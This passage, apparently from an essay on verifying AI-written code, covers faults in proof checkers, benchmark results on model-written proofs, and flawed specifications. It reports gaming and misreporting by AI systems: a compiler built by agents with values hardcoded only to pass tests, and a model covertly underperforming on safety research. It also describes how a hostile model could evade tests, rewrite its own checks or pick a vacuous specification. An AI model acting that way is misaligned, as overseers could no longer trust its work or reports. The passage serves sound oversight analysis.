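According to the September notes, these faults matter only for proofs from an untrusted source, because they require deliberately constructed input. A model that the team wants to keep outside the TCB is an untrusted source. The independent checker nanoda didn't have the July fault, but it shared one of the September faults. As with Wheeler's two compilers, a second checker helps only if it doesn't fail on the same input as the first.

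The runtime can fail too. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes (2026) had a Claude agent test the Lean version of zlib with more than 105 million runs. The agent found no memory faults in the proved code, which is an impressive result, but it found two faults outside what the proofs covered. One was a memory fault in Lean's runtime, which every Lean program and proof relies on, and a correction was awaiting approval when kirancodes wrote. The other was in the part that reads archive files, for which nobody had proved anything.

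### Can models write verified code?

*AlgoVeri* (2026) describes verified code as a triple (C, S, P) of implementation, specification and proof. Early results suggested that models were much better at writing implementations than proofs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports the results below for OpenAI's o3 model, which was tested in 2025 on VERINA, a set of 189 Lean tasks. The same paper cites a larger benchmark of 12,504 specifications, on which models produced verified programs for 82 percent of tasks in the language Dafny but only 27 percent in Lean.

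*VeriContest* (2026) tested ten models on 1,006 programming-contest problems in Rust. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), Sosso, Arora and Spitters gave coding agents the 161 Lean problems from CLEVER, an older benchmark.

| Test | Code alone | Specification | Proof | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA, o3 | 72.6% | 52.3% | 4.9% | Not given |
| *VeriContest*, best model | 97.51% | 57.16% | 13.82% | 6.76% |
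| CLEVER, best original results | Not given | 1.9% | 8.7% | 0.6% |
| CLEVER, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | Not given | 41.6% | 64.6% | 36.6% |

For CLEVER, the proof column includes writing the code. The rows differ in difficulty and method, so only the two CLEVER rows are roughly comparable. Even between those two, the later agents had better tools and more time. They could run Lean, read its error messages and try again, which probably explains part of the improvement.

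The last row understates what Claude could do, because many of CLEVER's own specifications were wrong. When Claude was allowed to prove its code against its own specification, it succeeded on 96.2 percent of the 157 problems that had no other defects. This figure counts only specifications that the agent, in a later analysis, judged to be valid readings of the problem. The problems are short, and stronger models have come out since.

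*Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports that an automated agent workflow produced over 1,200 machine-checked theorems about three existing codebases and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. The workflow is useful for finding bugs, but a team that relied on its theorems to approve code would still have the model in its TCB, because the agents also chose and wrote the specifications with almost no human involvement.

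### When the specification is wrong

Sosso and colleagues found faults in 80 of the CLEVER benchmark's 161 reference specifications, which people had written to define the correct behaviour of small functions. The benchmark's creators reviewed and accepted all of these findings. In 48 cases, the cause was a recurrent mistake in expressing a condition in Lean, such as writing "the input is valid and the output is right" instead of "if the input is valid, the output is right". No function can satisfy the first version when it receives an invalid input.

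Unlike an impossible specification, a weak one doesn't prevent a proof, and Claude proved code correct against 34 of the specifications with known faults. Sosso and colleagues exposed more of the faults by checking whether each reference specification was equivalent to one that a model had written independently. This resembles Wheeler's use of a second compiler and has a similar weakness, because both specifications can contain the same mistake.

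Models can help with this work. Over three sets of attempts, Claude produced at least one valid specification for 98.8 percent of the problems, according to Claude's own later analysis, which the researchers inspected. It may make fewer mistakes on short functions than the people who wrote the references. But the model stays outside the TCB only if someone else confirms the specification, as with policies for tool calls.

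A high verification rate can also mean that there was little to verify. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an earlier system that has a model write Dafny code. Dafny's verifier accepted 99.1 percent of its answers to HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. But 94.7 percent of the accepted programs had no postcondition, which is a statement of what the result must satisfy, so the verifier could check properties such as termination but not whether the program returned the right answer. Only 1.9 percent had a postcondition that referred to a definition in a separate specification.

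A program can state a meaningful postcondition without such a reference, so the 1.9 percent may leave out a few good ones. Requiring the reference doesn't solve the problem either. Vempaty and colleagues required it in their own system, and 11.48 percent of the verified programs on one set of Rust problems still failed hidden tests, as did 14.82 percent on another. Assuming that the tests and the translation into Rust were correct, they treat these failures as a sign that the specifications missed part of the requirement. They give the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification accepts any non-negative result, the function can return 0 for the list (5, 3, 7).

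Type-checking a specification would not catch this error. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) points out that type-checking finds mistakes in form but doesn't show that a specification matches the user's intent. A better check, used in VeriContest, is to run the specification on outputs already known to be right or wrong. For example, a sorting specification that accepts (1, 3) as the answer for (3, 1, 3) is too weak. This check finds only the gaps that the chosen examples reveal.

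### Tests and reviewers

Most teams check an agent's code with tests and a human reviewer instead of proofs. Tests need no formal specification, and they catch many ordinary bugs with little effort. But a test covers only the inputs it uses. A sorting function could pass a hundred tests by storing the hundred expected answers. De Moura gives a real example, a C compiler of 100,000 lines that Anthropic built with parallel agents in two weeks. It could compile Linux, but it contained fixed values that were there only to pass its tests.

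Generated inputs would probably expose that shortcut, and it is harder for the model to tailor code to tests it never sees. But a hostile model could still write code that misbehaves only on an input that no test is likely to contain. By the membership test, passing a finite set of tests doesn't remove the model from the TCB unless the function has so few possible inputs that the tests can cover them all. The tests are also in the TCB if the team relies on them, so an agent that can rewrite them can weaken its own check.

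A reviewer can compare the code directly with an informal request and can notice something that neither a test nor a proof was designed to find, such as a network request in a function that should only sort. But people overlook faults even in important code. De Moura's example is Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL that reviewers missed for two years and that exposed private communications. He argues that review can't reliably find vulnerabilities that an author has deliberately made subtle. Reviewers may also become less careful with practice, as the rising approval rates for agents' code suggested.

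These limits matter because model-written code has often been insecure. De Moura wrote in February 2026 that nearly half of it failed basic security tests and that newer, larger models did not produce significantly safer code. That describes the models available at the time, but a team can't assume a later model's code is safe just because it works.

De Moura also writes that a proof "cannot be gamed". Apart from faults in the checker, this is true when the specification is fixed and complete, because the proof covers every input. But a model can game a proof if it can choose the specification or leave it nearly empty. Tests, proofs and review therefore work better together. Tests can reveal a weak specification, a proof can cover the inputs that nobody tested, and a reviewer can concentrate on the specification. For a sorting function, the reviewer reads two conditions instead of the whole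 program, but a real feature may need a much longer specification, which is harder to review.

### Requests that no proof can settle

Many requests are too vague to have a single correct specification. In CLEVER, 13 problems with sound reference specifications also allowed other reasonable readings, usually about how to treat unusual inputs, even though each problem was a short description of a single function with examples. A request to make a settings page easier to use can be interpreted in far more ways, and a proof can't establish which one the developer meant.

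*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) calls this gap between intent and specification the bottleneck for reliable AI-written code. It reports that asking users to clarify their intent interactively makes developers significantly more accurate on benchmark problems. It lists how to specify a change to a program among the unsolved problems. A coding agent spends much of its time on such changes, usually in projects that have no formal specification.

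Omitted work is another gap. If the developer asks for a new sorting function and for every old call to use it, a proof about the function doesn't show that the agent updated the calls. An omission is consistent with the policy that the code does only what the developer asked for, but violates a policy that it does everything the developer asked for. A proof can enforce the second policy only if the specification lists every part of the job.

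Poor effort is harder to specify. An agent may deliver correct code that is slow or difficult to maintain, or report that a task is impossible after a half-hearted attempt. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model had covertly underperformed on some safety research tasks. A proof checker would accept such work if it met the specification, because the checker cannot compare it with what the model could have done.
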